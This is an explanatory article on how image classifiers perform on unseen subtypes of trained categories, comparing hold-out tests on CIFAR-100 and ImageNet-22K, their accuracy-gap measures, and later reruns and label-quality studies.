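# How image classifiers handle unseen subtypes of known categories: hold-out tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-22K

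## What a hold-out test of subtypes measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a classifier has learned the label "dog" from photographs of poodles and terriers, and is then given a photograph of a Dalmatian. The right label, "dog", is still on the list, but no training photograph showed that breed. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses this case to introduce the problem. It is bound to come up in practice, because no collection of training photographs contains every kind of dog, vehicle or fungus.

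A hold-out test of subtypes measures how well a classifier recognizes new subtypes of categories it was trained on. A researcher takes a set of broad categories such as "dog", divides each into subtypes such as breeds, trains the classifier on some of the subtypes (the seen ones), and counts how often it names the right broad category for the others (the unseen ones). Papers may call a broad category a superclass, supertype or coarse class, and a subtype a subclass, fine class or subpopulation. Classifiers do worse on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured losses of 7 to 40 percentage points, depending on the network and the image collection.

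### Classifiers and the collections they learn from

The classifiers in these tests are neural networks, which process pictures through layers of arithmetic using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For each picture, the network computes a probability for every label on its list and predicts the most probable one. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable for a collection of labelled pictures called the training set. Researchers keep other labelled pictures out of training to use as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it labels incorrectly.

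Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers often start with one already trained on a big general collection of images (pretraining) and adapt it to a new list of labels (fine-tuning). The form of fine-tuning that needs the least computation changes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into label probabilities. The earlier layers keep their old weights and are together called a frozen backbone.

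Most of the material comes from two collections, of which CIFAR-100 is the smaller. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Every image has both a fine and a coarse label, which a hold-out test requires. Each of the 20 coarse classes contains five fine ones. "Fish", for instance, consists of aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout.

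ImageNet is far larger, and its labels come from WordNet, a lexical database that orders the meanings of English words from general to specific. A synset (short for "synonym set") is one meaning together with all the words that express it. The ImageNet project says WordNet has more than 100,000 synsets, over 80,000 of them nouns, and set out to collect about 1,000 images for each synset. The project now reports 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets. Papers call this collection ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K, depending on how they round the number of synsets. ImageNet-1K is a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, and is the dataset usually used for pretraining.

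Deng and colleagues (2009) kept WordNet's "is-a" links when they built ImageNet, such as those from poodle to dog and from dog to animal. These links can be used to find every synset that is a kind of dog. Most of ImageNet's 21,841 synsets are missing from ImageNet-1K, so there are many subtypes that a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K has not trained on.

### The test in symbols

Su and colleagues give the cleanest formal statement. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of all subtypes and $\mathcal{J}$ the set of broad categories. A map $g$ sends each subtype $k$ to the one broad category that contains it, so that

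$$g(\text{poodle}) = g(\text{terrier}) = g(\text{Dalmatian}) = \text{dog}.$$

The researcher splits $\mathcal{K}$ into a seen set $S$ and an unseen set $U$, which have no member in common and together make up all of $\mathcal{K}$. One condition ties the two sets together:

$$g(S) = g(U) = \mathcal{J}.$$

In words, every broad category has at least one seen and at least one unseen subtype. If a category had no seen subtypes, the classifier could not have learned its label. A category with no unseen subtypes would count towards the score on seen subtypes but not the score on unseen ones, so the two scores would cover different sets of categories.

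The classifier trains on pictures $x$ of subtypes in $S$ and outputs a predicted broad category $\hat{j}(x)$. A prediction for a picture of subtype $y$ is correct when $\hat{j}(x) = g(y)$. Nobody asks the classifier to say "Dalmatian"; "dog" earns full marks. This gives two accuracies:

$$a_S = P\big(\hat{j}(x) = g(y) \mid y \in S\big), \qquad a_U = P\big(\hat{j}(x) = g(y) \mid y \in U\big).$$

$a_S$ is measured on new photographs of seen subtypes, such as photographs of poodles that were not in the training set. The ordinary difficulty of classifying a new photograph therefore affects both accuracies. The gap between them reflects the novelty of the unseen subtypes and any difference in how hard the two groups of subtypes are to recognise. Santurkar and colleagues address the difference in difficulty by dividing the subtypes at random, which should make the groups about equally hard on average.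 Other versions of the test split the subtypes by some other rule and lack this protection.

An unseen subtype has to be kept out of every stage of building the classifier. In their main experiments, Su and colleagues exclude pictures of unseen subtypes from all training and from model selection, where researchers pick the best of several saved versions of a network. The same rule applies to pretraining. If a network was pretrained on pictures of Dalmatians, leaving them out of fine-tuning shows very little about how it handles unseen subtypes.

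Researchers have trained the broad-category classifier in two main ways. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and retrained the last layer to predict 25 broad categories. These networks had already learned to tell many subtypes apart before they were trained on broad labels. Su and colleagues, like Santurkar and colleagues, mostly trained from scratch on broad labels alone, so those networks never received a subtype label.

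### How large is the gap?

The size of the drop from seen to unseen subtypes depends on how it is expressed. The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy in percentage points, $d = a_S - a_U$, which Su and colleagues report. Santurkar and colleagues prefer relative accuracy, $a_U / a_S$, the fraction of its accuracy that a classifier keeps on unseen subtypes, because they were comparing training methods, which can also change accuracy on the seen subtypes. A third option is the ratio of error rates, $(1 - a_U)/(1 - a_S)$, which is how many times more often the classifier is wrong on unseen subtypes than on seen ones.

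These measures can disagree, and a little algebra shows why. Written in terms of the gap $d$, with accuracies as fractions of 1,

$$\frac{a_U}{a_S} = 1 - \frac{d}{a_S}, \qquad \frac{1 - a_U}{1 - a_S} = 1 + \frac{d}{1 - a_S}.$$

If $d$ stays fixed while $a_S$ rises, relative accuracy and the error ratio both rise, so the classifier looks better by the first measure and worse by the second. For example, with a gap of 30 points, a classifier that falls from 60% to 30% keeps half its accuracy and makes 1.75 times as many errors. One that falls from 95% to 65% keeps more than two thirds of its accuracy but makes seven times as many errors.

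This happens with real networks. The table shows accuracies that Su and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) on two BREEDS tasks. Living-17 has 17 categories of living things, and Nonliving-26 has 26 categories of man-made objects. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Task | Network | Seen accuracy (%) | Unseen accuracy (%) | Gap (points, rounded) | Relative accuracy | Error ratio |
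|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonliving-26 | ResNet-18 | 84.1 | 46.5 | 38 | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | ViT-B/16 | 63.2 | 30.3 | 33 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 61.4 | 29 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| Living-17 | ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 42.5 | 37 | 0.53 | 2.8 |

ViT-B/16 has the smaller error ratio on both the man-made objects and the living things, while ResNet-18 has the better relative accuracy on both. The gap in points is smaller for ViT-B/16 on the man-made objects and for ResNet-18 on the living things. ResNet-18 is more accurate on seen and unseen subtypes in both tasks, so choosing by error ratio alone would select the less accurate network each time.

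Earlier work on damaged images shows that the choice of measure matters. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled networks' errors on such images so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 100. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, a clear improvement, when they counted all errors, but 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, when they counted only the errors that the damage added. They concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in plain accuracy.

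A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero, a relative accuracy of 1 and an error ratio of 1, which is a perfect result on every measure. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) warns more generally that a classifier may close the gap while its accuracies fall. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, suggest a more careful procedure. They use ordinary networks to fit a curve that predicts accuracy on the changed test set from accuracy on the standard one, and they credit a network only for accuracy above the curve ("effective robustness"). They also require the new training method to raise accuracy on the changed test set ("relative robustness", which is different from relative accuracy). For hold-out tests, a simple safeguard is to report $a_S$ and $a_U$ next to any summary measure.

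### Similar problems that the test leaves out

Researchers study many ways in which test pictures can differ from training pictures, and it is easy to mix them up.

Image corruption degrades a photograph without changing the objects in it, whereas a photograph of an unseen subtype can be perfectly sharp. ImageNet-C, the main benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ordinary ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity.

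A change in proportions is milder than a hold-out because every subtype still appears in training, but in a different mix. For example, the training set might have nine poodles to one terrier, with the reverse in use. The literature calls both cases "subpopulation shift", and Santurkar and colleagues specify that they mean the harsher one, in which training contains none of the test subtypes.

In zero-shot recognition, the classifier has to recognise a category for which it had no training pictures, usually with the help of a verbal or numerical description. This adds a category to the list of possible answers, whereas a hold-out test leaves the list unchanged.

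Out-of-distribution detection concerns inputs that belong to no known category, such as a photograph of a teapot given to a classifier of animals. The classifier should reject that photograph. Rejecting a photograph of a Dalmatian would be a mistake, even if the training images included no Dalmatians, because the correct answer, "dog", is one of the classifier's categories.

### Where the question came from

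Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) proposed the test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* while looking for something more fundamental than resistance to blur and noise. They argued that a classifier should learn the essential structure of a class and ignore unimportant surface variation. They divided surface variation into style, meaning how an object is drawn, and subtype, meaning variation among members of a broad class that share its essential characteristics.

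Their first experiments used ICONS-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes that they assembled from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. For the style test, they withheld every icon in Microsoft's style. For the subtype test, they withheld 50 subtypes, such as the ducks in the class "bird", and trained networks to name the broad class using the remaining icons. Three networks scored between 57.5% and 60.0% on the withheld subtypes. The same three designs scored 97% or more when the researchers withheld only one version of icons that existed in several versions, so the low scores were not due to having too few icons to learn from. In an appendix, the researchers ran the subtype test on photographs from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-22K, which they chose because both have a hierarchy of classes.

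The 2019 paper superseded this one and replaced the icons with ImageNet-P, a benchmark of slightly altered photographs, as its second main benchmark. It moved the subtype question to an appendix, which describes the ImageNet-22K test and gives a simpler motivation for it. People can recognize a bird even if they have never seen its species before, and a network that has learned what makes something a bird should be able to do the same.

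It is debatable how much a score reveals about a category's "essential structure". High accuracy on unseen subtypes means that the network has found something the subtypes share, but for fish that could be the blue water behind them. Low accuracy may mean that the network relied on surface features of the subtypes it saw, or that the category has no common look. For example, CIFAR-100 puts bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains in "vehicles 1", and lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors in "vehicles 2". If the streetcar is held out, a sensible person who has seen where the buses and trains went would put it in "vehicles 1", and the test would count that as wrong.

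Santurkar and colleagues checked their own categories for this defect by testing people. Participants saw example pictures from two unnamed categories at a time and sorted pictures of unseen subtypes between them. They were only slightly less accurate than on new pictures of seen subtypes. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than the participants on seen subtypes but less accurate on unseen ones.

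## The CIFAR-100 test: holding out one to four of five subtypes

CIFAR-100 suits a hold-out test because every broad category has five subtypes, and every subtype has the same number of photographs. In their 2018 preprint, Hendrycks and Dietterich used this structure to vary how much of each category a classifier was trained on. The procedure had four steps.

1. Withhold one subtype from each of the 20 broad categories.
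2. Train a network on the other 80 subtypes to predict the broad category.
3. Test the network on the 20 withheld subtypes and record how often it names the wrong broad category.
4. Repeat with two, three and four subtypes withheld from each category, and average the four error rates.

The network was a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the usual width. Its average error rate was 13.2% on seen subtypes and 59.7% on unseen ones, an error ratio of 4.5. Its average accuracy was therefore 86.8% on seen subtypes and 40.3% on unseen ones, a gap of 46.5 percentage points and a relative accuracy of 0.46.

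Random guessing among 20 categories would give an error rate of 95%, so the network did learn something that carries over to new subtypes. Its accuracy was 81.8 points above chance on seen subtypes and 35.3 points above on unseen ones. By that measure, it kept about 43% of its advantage over guessing when the subtypes changed.

### What the average hides

Hendrycks and Dietterich don't report results separately for each number of withheld subtypes, and the four runs are very different tests. The table shows what each run involves, assuming the network trains on all 500 training images of every seen subtype.

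| Withheld per category | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 10,000 |

With four subtypes withheld, the only fish in training might be trout. Nothing in the training pictures would show whether the label means fish in general or just trout. If the only aquatic mammal in training was the whale, classifying a shark as an aquatic mammal would be a reasonable mistake. With one subtype withheld, the network has four kinds of fish to learn from, and the fifth is more likely to resemble one of them. The error rate therefore probably rises with the number withheld. If so, it was below the 59.7% average with one subtype withheld and above it with four, but the average alone isn't enough to work out how far.

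The first run also has four times as many training images as the last, so even four separate results would not show whether a network did badly because it was trained on fewer subtypes or on fewer images.

Averaging is also kinder to one measure of the gap than to the other two. Write $e_U(k)$ and $e_S(k)$ for the error rates on unseen and seen subtypes when $k$ subtypes per category are withheld. Then

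$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big(e_U(k) - e_S(k)\big) = \bar{e}_U - \bar{e}_S = 59.7 - 13.2 = 46.5,$$

so 46.5 points really is the average gap, provided that the 13.2% covers the same four runs, as the wording suggests. Ratios do not work this way. The relative accuracy of 0.46 and the error ratio of 4.5 are ratios of averages, and the average of the four separate ratios could be different.

The preprint also does not state which subtypes Hendrycks and Dietterich withheld, or whether they tried several choices. The choice could matter a good deal, because some of the ten ways to withhold two of five subtypes make the test easier than others. For example, a network trained on oaks and maples will probably classify willows as trees more reliably than palms.

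### The 2026 rerun

The 2019 paper that superseded the preprint omits the CIFAR-100 test, and its appendix on subtypes gives no reason for the omission. Su and colleagues ran a version of the test again in 2026, as a small part of a study of several image collections.

They always withheld two subtypes per category, leaving 60 seen and 40 unseen, and trained two small networks from scratch on the broad labels. The next table compares the networks' accuracies with the 2018 averages. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies.

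| Test | Network | Withheld per category | Seen accuracy (%) | Unseen accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative accuracy | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wide ResNet 40-2 | 1 to 4, averaged | 86.8 | 40.3 | 46.5 | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| 2026 | AlexNet | 2 | 72.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| 2026 | ResNet-18 | 2 | 84.7 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 0.53 | 3.6 |

ResNet-18 is the closer match to the 2018 network, and its gap is about 7 points smaller than that network's. The 2026 study has no runs with three or four subtypes withheld, which may explain some of the difference. The networks and training recipes also differ, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. The rerun does confirm the rough size of the effect. A network that is right about 85% of the time on familiar subtypes is wrong more than half the time on new ones.

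AlexNet had the smaller gap and the smaller error ratio, but it was less accurate than ResNet-18 on both seen and unseen subtypes. ResNet-18's advantage shrank from 12.7 points on seen subtypes to 7.6 points on unseen ones.

The 2026 figures come from single training runs. Each unseen accuracy is measured on 4,000 test images of unseen subtypes, so the standard error from the choice of images is less than one percentage point. The choice of subtypes probably adds more uncertainty. Su and colleagues retrained with a second random seed and found similar calibration gaps, but they changed only the network's starting weights and withheld the same 40 subtypes.

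They also tried training the networks to name the seen subtypes first, then freezing them and fitting a new last layer for the broad categories. AlexNet's gap fell from 34.8 to 33.6 points, and ResNet-18's stayed at 39.9. So the gap on CIFAR-100 does not arise simply because the networks never had to tell subtypes apart.

### Categories that ignore appearance

Some of these errors may come from how CIFAR-100 groups its classes. For example, it puts streetcars in "vehicles 2" but buses and trains in "vehicles 1". Krizhevsky, who helped create the dataset, concedes on its web page that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and bears are not really carnivores, although the dataset groups them that way.

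Other researchers have encountered the same three cases. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-100 training images. The workers chose a broad category first and then a subtype, so the categories had to make sense to them. Wei and colleagues moved only one of the 100 subtypes, putting the streetcar with the buses and trains, and renamed two categories so that the names mention mushrooms and bears.

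Neural networks have trouble with these subtypes even when they have trained on them. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) lists the subtype in each broad category on which an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier does worst. It was the streetcar in "vehicles 2", the mushroom in "fruit and vegetables", and the bear in "large carnivores". If the worst subtype in each category were random, the chance of getting all three would be 1 in 125. The worst in "vehicles 1" was the bus, which would make sense if the network confused buses with streetcars, but the list does not include the wrong labels the network chose.

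Misfiling could explain at most a quarter of the gap, and probably much less. In the 2026 test, each unseen subtype supplies 100 of the 4,000 test images, or 2.5 points of accuracy. If the streetcar, mushroom and bear were all unseen and ResNet-18 got every picture of them wrong, correcting those errors would add 7.5 points and still leave a gap of about 32. Misfiling can also cause errors on related subtypes, since a model trained on streetcars labelled "vehicles 2" may give unseen buses and trains the same label. If the bus, train, mushroom and bear were all unseen and always misclassified, correcting those errors would add 10 points.

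A less obvious problem affects more subtypes. Five of the 20 categories consist of mammals, sorted by size, diet and habitat: small mammals, medium-sized mammals, large carnivores, large omnivores and herbivores, and aquatic mammals. A fox is a medium-sized mammal and a wolf is a large carnivore, but they look much alike, and a close-up photograph gives little sense of an animal's size. A network trained on wolves but not foxes is therefore likely to classify a fox as a large carnivore.

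The workers' mistakes suggest that such cases are common. Wei and colleagues found that workers often confused foxes with wolves, and snakes ("reptiles") with worms ("non-insect invertebrates"). They also confused sharks, whales, dolphins and trout, which are split between "fish" and "aquatic mammals". About 40% of the workers' subtype labels disagreed with the original ones, and in nearly two thirds of those cases the broad category was wrong as well. If the broad categories followed appearance closely, more of the mistakes would have stayed within a single category, such as mistaking a cockroach for a beetle.

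The five mammal categories contribute 10 of the 40 unseen subtypes in the 2026 test, so they account for 25 points of accuracy. The effect of awkward boundaries must be far smaller than that, since networks surely get some of those pictures right and some of the errors would occur under any grouping. Still, awkward boundaries could matter much more than the few subtypes that are plainly in the wrong category. Measuring the effect would require the unseen accuracy of each category, which Su and colleagues report for their ImageNet test but not for CIFAR-100. It would also help to give people the same task, as Santurkar and colleagues did for the BREEDS categories.

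### Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels

The other possible cause is image size. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels, about one fiftieth of the 50,176 in the 224-by-224 images that most ImageNet classifiers use. Su and colleagues call their CIFAR-100 test a "low-resolution sanity check" and rely mainly on larger photographs.

Low resolution makes the pictures hard to recognise, and Wei and colleagues blame it for some of the workers' confusions. Of the broad labels the workers chose, 25.6% differed from the original ones, even though the researchers had enlarged the pictures to 96 by 96 pixels and supplied an example photograph of each subtype. This is a pessimistic estimate of what people can see, because the workers had a time limit, earned bonuses for volume and faced no check on accuracy. The pictures contain more information than the workers got out of them, since the Wide ResNet had an error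 rate of 13.2% on seen subtypes.

Pictures of seen subtypes are just as small, though, so low resolution could produce a gap only if it did more harm to the unseen ones. That is plausible, because a network might classify a familiar bus by its colour and outline but an unfamiliar vehicle only by details such as wheels and windows, which shrinking the picture tends to destroy.

Networks can lose 35 or 40 points on larger pictures too, which suggests that small picture size is not the main cause. On Nonliving-26, with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-18 came within two points of its CIFAR-100 accuracies on both seen and unseen subtypes. On Living-17, its gap was about 11 points smaller. AlexNet lost 35.9 points on Nonliving-26 and 33.0 on Living-17, compared with 34.8 on CIFAR-100.

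Resolution could still have an effect. The BREEDS tasks have different categories, two seen subtypes per category instead of three, and more than twice as many training images per subtype, and these differences could hide it. A cleaner experiment would shrink the BREEDS photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and repeat the test with everything else unchanged. Resolution may matter because when Hendrycks and Dietterich applied their image corruptions to 32-by-32 pictures, the results did not predict how well networks would handle corruption in larger ones.

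### The same test on icons

The Icons-50 test in the 2018 preprint uses no blurry photographs. A 20-layer ResNet scored 57.5% on the withheld subtypes, a 40-layer DenseNet 58.7% and a 29-layer ResNeXt 60.0%, compared with 2% for guessing.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also shrank these icons to 32 by 32 pixels, and accuracy on new versions of familiar icons was still 97% or more, so small images are no obstacle when the drawing is clean and the subject is known. These scores are 38 to 40 points higher than those on unseen subtypes, a gap close to ResNet-18's on CIFAR-100. But the two sets of scores come from separate training runs, and a new version of an icon may be nearly a copy of the old one. The high scores therefore probably overstate accuracy on seen subtypes, which would make the true gap smaller.

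The three networks are only 2.5 points apart, so their order means little. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that the ResNet came last here but first, with 58.3%, when they withheld all icons in Microsoft's style, and they conclude that style and subtype test different abilities. One training technique, Shake-Shake regularisation, improved both scores. The icon classes also have unclear boundaries. "Fast Train" and "Vehicle" are separate classes, so an unseen kind of train or tram could fall in the wrong one, as the streetcar does in CIFAR-100.

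## The ImageNet-22K test: 25 broad categories and thousands of unseen subtypes

ImageNet allows a much larger hold-out test than CIFAR-100, with bigger photographs and thousands of subtypes. These subtypes already have a ready-made split, because ImageNet-1K contains only some of ImageNet-22K's synsets. In their 2018 preprint, Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed out that networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K were easy to obtain and had not been trained on the remaining synsets.

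They picked 25 broad categories by hand and gave each one's WordNet ID so that others could find the same synsets. Twelve are animals: amphibian, aquatic mammal, bear, big cat, bird, cat, dog, fish, hoofed animal, insect, primate and reptile. Eight are man-made: appliance, building, clothing, electronic equipment, footwear, musical instrument, utensil and vehicle. The other five are beverage, fruit, fungus, geological formation and vegetable. The ID for "vehicle" belongs to a synset that Su and colleagues label "wheeled vehicle", so the category presumably excludes boats and aircraft.

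A subtype of one of these categories counts as seen if it is an ImageNet-1K class, and as unseen if it appears only in ImageNet-22K. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned the last layer of each pretrained network on pictures of seen subtypes, then measured accuracy on seen and unseen subtypes separately. The 2018 preprint mentions only "fine-tuning", but the 2019 paper specifies the last layer. This detail matters because fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the network's features as they were after it was trained to distinguish 1,000 classes.

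### One photograph, step by step

Take a photograph of a cardinal, a red songbird. ImageNet-1K has classes for robins and house finches but none for cardinals, so the cardinal is an unseen subtype of "bird". (The Dalmatian, the example of an unseen subtype at the start, would not work here. ImageNet-1K has a Dalmatian class, so these networks have all trained on Dalmatians.)

The frozen backbone turns the photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50. The new last layer then computes a score for each broad category $j$,

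$$s_j(x) = w_j \cdot \phi(x) + b_j,$$

and the network predicts the category with the highest score. Fine-tuning adjusts only the weights $w_j$ and $b_j$. For ResNet-50 that is 25 × 2,049 = 51,225 numbers, out of more than 23 million in the whole network.

Before fine-tuning, the network always misclassified the cardinal because none of its 1,000 classes included cardinals. It might have answered "house finch". After fine-tuning, confusing the two birds does no harm, because an image that resembles a house finch will probably score highest for "bird". The test counts an error when $\phi(x)$ looks more like another category, for instance if the network responds to a red shape among leaves and answers "fruit".

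### What Hendrycks and Dietterich reported

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested eight networks, from AlexNet to the much newer ResNeXt-101, and plotted each one's seen and unseen accuracy against its pretraining accuracy. They found unseen subtypes "noticeably harder for classifiers" and thought the gap should have been far smaller, given that the networks had only 25 categories to choose from and had trained on millions of images.

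The accuracies appear only in the figure, whose accuracy axis is labelled from 65% to 100%. This suggests that no network had a gap much above 35 points. All of the networks recognised most unseen subtypes, whereas random guessing among 25 categories would score 4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test people on the same pictures, so their view that the gap is too large is based on intuition. That intuition is reasonable, since the participants Santurkar and colleagues tested on the BREEDS categories lost only a little accuracy on unseen subtypes.

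### Were the seen test pictures new to the networks?

Hendrycks and Dietterich do not say which pictures of seen subtypes they used for testing. The networks had already trained on the ImageNet-1K training set, which has about 1,300 pictures per class, and a network usually does better on pictures it trained on than on new ones. If the test used those old pictures, the measured gap would be the sum of two effects:

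$$a_S^{\text{old}} - a_U = \big(a_S^{\text{old}} - a_S\big) + \big(a_S - a_U\big).$$

The first bracket is the advantage a classifier has on pictures it has already trained on, which has nothing to do with subtypes. Keeping the test pictures out of fine-tuning would not remove this advantage, because the backbone would still have trained on them. The second bracket is the seen-unseen gap.

This would have been an easy mistake to make, because ImageNet-22K contains ImageNet-1K. Anyone who samples images of seen subtypes from the larger collection may include training images unless they filter them out. But the main experiments in the 2019 paper use ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from the training set, and Hendrycks and Dietterich may well have used them here too.

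The possible distortion is limited. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if a network is 90% accurate on new pictures of seen subtypes, testing it on old ones could raise its accuracy by at most 10 points. That would seriously distort a 30-point gap, but it couldn't account for all of it.

### The 2026 rebuild

Su and colleagues rebuilt the test with the same 25 categories and the same rule for dividing subtypes. Their version, IN-25, has 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subtypes, or about ten unseen for every seen one. It is the largest of five tests in their study:

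| Test | Broad categories | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Training images (approx.) | Seen test images | Unseen test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 25 | 383 | 3,872 | 488,644 | 7,179 | 7,500 |
| iNat-25 | 25 | 3,427 | 3,427 | 171,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 60,108 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 39,780 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

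iNat-25 uses wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist project. Its broad categories are biological orders and its subtypes are species.

The researchers split the images of seen subtypes into three non-overlapping sets. They trained on the first, used the second to choose the best saved version of each network, and kept the third for testing.

The IN-25 test used five networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network. Each was trained from random weights, using only the 25 broad labels, for up to 50 passes through the training pictures.

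The seen subtypes are very unevenly distributed. Dogs account for 117 of the 383, while fungus and beverage have one each. If the test pictures followed those proportions, nearly a third of the seen ones would show dogs, and the score would depend heavily on a category that networks classify easily. Su and colleagues balanced the test sets instead. The unseen set has 7,500 pictures, or 300 per category. The seen set has 321 fewer, probably because fungus and beverage did not have enough spare pictures.

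Balancing leaves an average of fewer than two pictures per unseen subtype (7,500 pictures for 3,872 subtypes). That is enough to compare categories, but not to identify which individual subtypes a network fails on.

The study is a preprint, and every result in its main tables comes from a single training run. Su and colleagues released their code and lists of the subtypes, so other researchers can rebuild the same split. This is an improvement on the original test, which came with a list of categories and a figure.

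### ResNet-50: 91.0% on seen subtypes, 60.7% on unseen

ResNet-50, the network that Su and colleagues use for most of their analysis, named the right category for 91.0% of pictures of seen subtypes and 60.7% of pictures of unseen ones. This is a drop of 30.3 points, or a third of its accuracy, and its error rate was 4.4 times as high on unseen subtypes.

The random choice of test pictures has little effect on the gap. If the pictures were independent, its standard error would be about 0.7 points. Variation between training runs adds some uncertainty, but the other four networks also had gaps of 29 to 34 points, so the result is not a fluke of one run.

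The network started from random weights and did not train on any of the test pictures of seen subtypes, so both accuracies, including the 91.0%, were measured on new photographs. This settles the main doubt about the 2019 test, at least for the new networks.

It also changes what the test measures. The original test measures whether a description of pictures that a network learned by telling apart 1,000 classes, such as robins and house finches, also works for new kinds of bird. For the 2026 networks, which had fewer than half a million training pictures, the test measures whether broad labels alone can teach a network a category well enough that it recognizes new subtypes. The 30.3-point gap is therefore not an estimate of the gap in the 2019 figure.

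Su and colleagues ran one experiment that is much closer to the original. They froze the backbone of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K and fitted the model to the 25 categories. Its gap was 28.0 points, only slightly smaller than the 30.3 points for the network trained from scratch.

The researchers do not say whether the pretrained backbone had already trained on the test pictures of seen subtypes, but it probably had. IN-25 has about 1,280 training pictures per seen subtype, close to the number per class in the ImageNet-1K training set, so its pictures of seen subtypes most likely come from that set. Earlier training on these pictures would raise accuracy on seen subtypes but not on unseen ones, so the true gap for the pretrained network may be somewhat below 28 points. A fair comparison would use ImageNet-1K's validation pictures to test the network on seen subtypes.

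Neither version of the test divides the subtypes into seen and unseen groups at random. ImageNet-1K's creators chose its classes for their own purposes, and the synsets they left out may be rarer, vaguer or harder to photograph. Some of the omitted synsets also overlap with seen subtypes, which would make the test easier. Pooling all 4,255 subtypes, dividing them at random and training again could show how much the choice of split affects the results.

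### How reliable are the labels?

All the unseen pictures come from the part of ImageNet-22K outside ImageNet-1K, which researchers have examined less closely. If the labels there are worse, the test will count some correct answers on unseen subtypes as wrong. The 2026 rebuild uses the same source, so it has the same weakness.

ImageNet-1K also has labelling errors. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that, of 10,000 ImageNet pictures shown to annotators, 150 had an official label that no annotator thought applied. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 6% of ImageNet-1K's validation labels are wrong. They also examined 2,597 validation pictures, out of 50,000, that a recent relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Of these, 655 clearly showed something outside those classes, 962 belonged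 to one of them, and the annotators could not settle the other 980.

Many such errors are harmless in a hold-out test, because only the broad category counts. Of the 655 pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed as outsiders, 358 showed a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a related species. One showed a Denison barb labelled "electric ray", but both are fish, so the broad label "fish" would still be right.

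The closest thing to a survey for ImageNet-22K is *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which examines five collections that other researchers had drawn from ImageNet-21K on the assumption that the pictures showed nothing from ImageNet-1K's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each collection and found that between 20% and 53% did show an ImageNet-1K object.

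These percentages are not rates of wrong labels, and the problems they measure could raise or lower the score on a hold-out test. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the class "police dog", which mostly shows German shepherds. "Dog" is the right answer for those pictures, but German shepherds are a seen subtype, so the network gets an easy point. In other pictures, an extra object can lead to a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognised some oranges in the background but not the flying fox in front of them. If a hold-out test included a monkey in a similar scene, the network might answer "fruit" and lose the point.

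Unlabelled objects can also turn up in the training pictures. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) introduced a different benchmark, with seen classes from ImageNet-1K and unseen ones from ImageNet-21K. The researchers tested classifiers trained on one group of classes on pictures of the other, then inspected some of the roughly 2.7% that received a confidence above 0.99. In several cases, an "unseen" concept had arguably appeared in training under another label. The researchers did not think this affected their findings much. In a hold-out test, such overlap would tend to make the gap look smaller.

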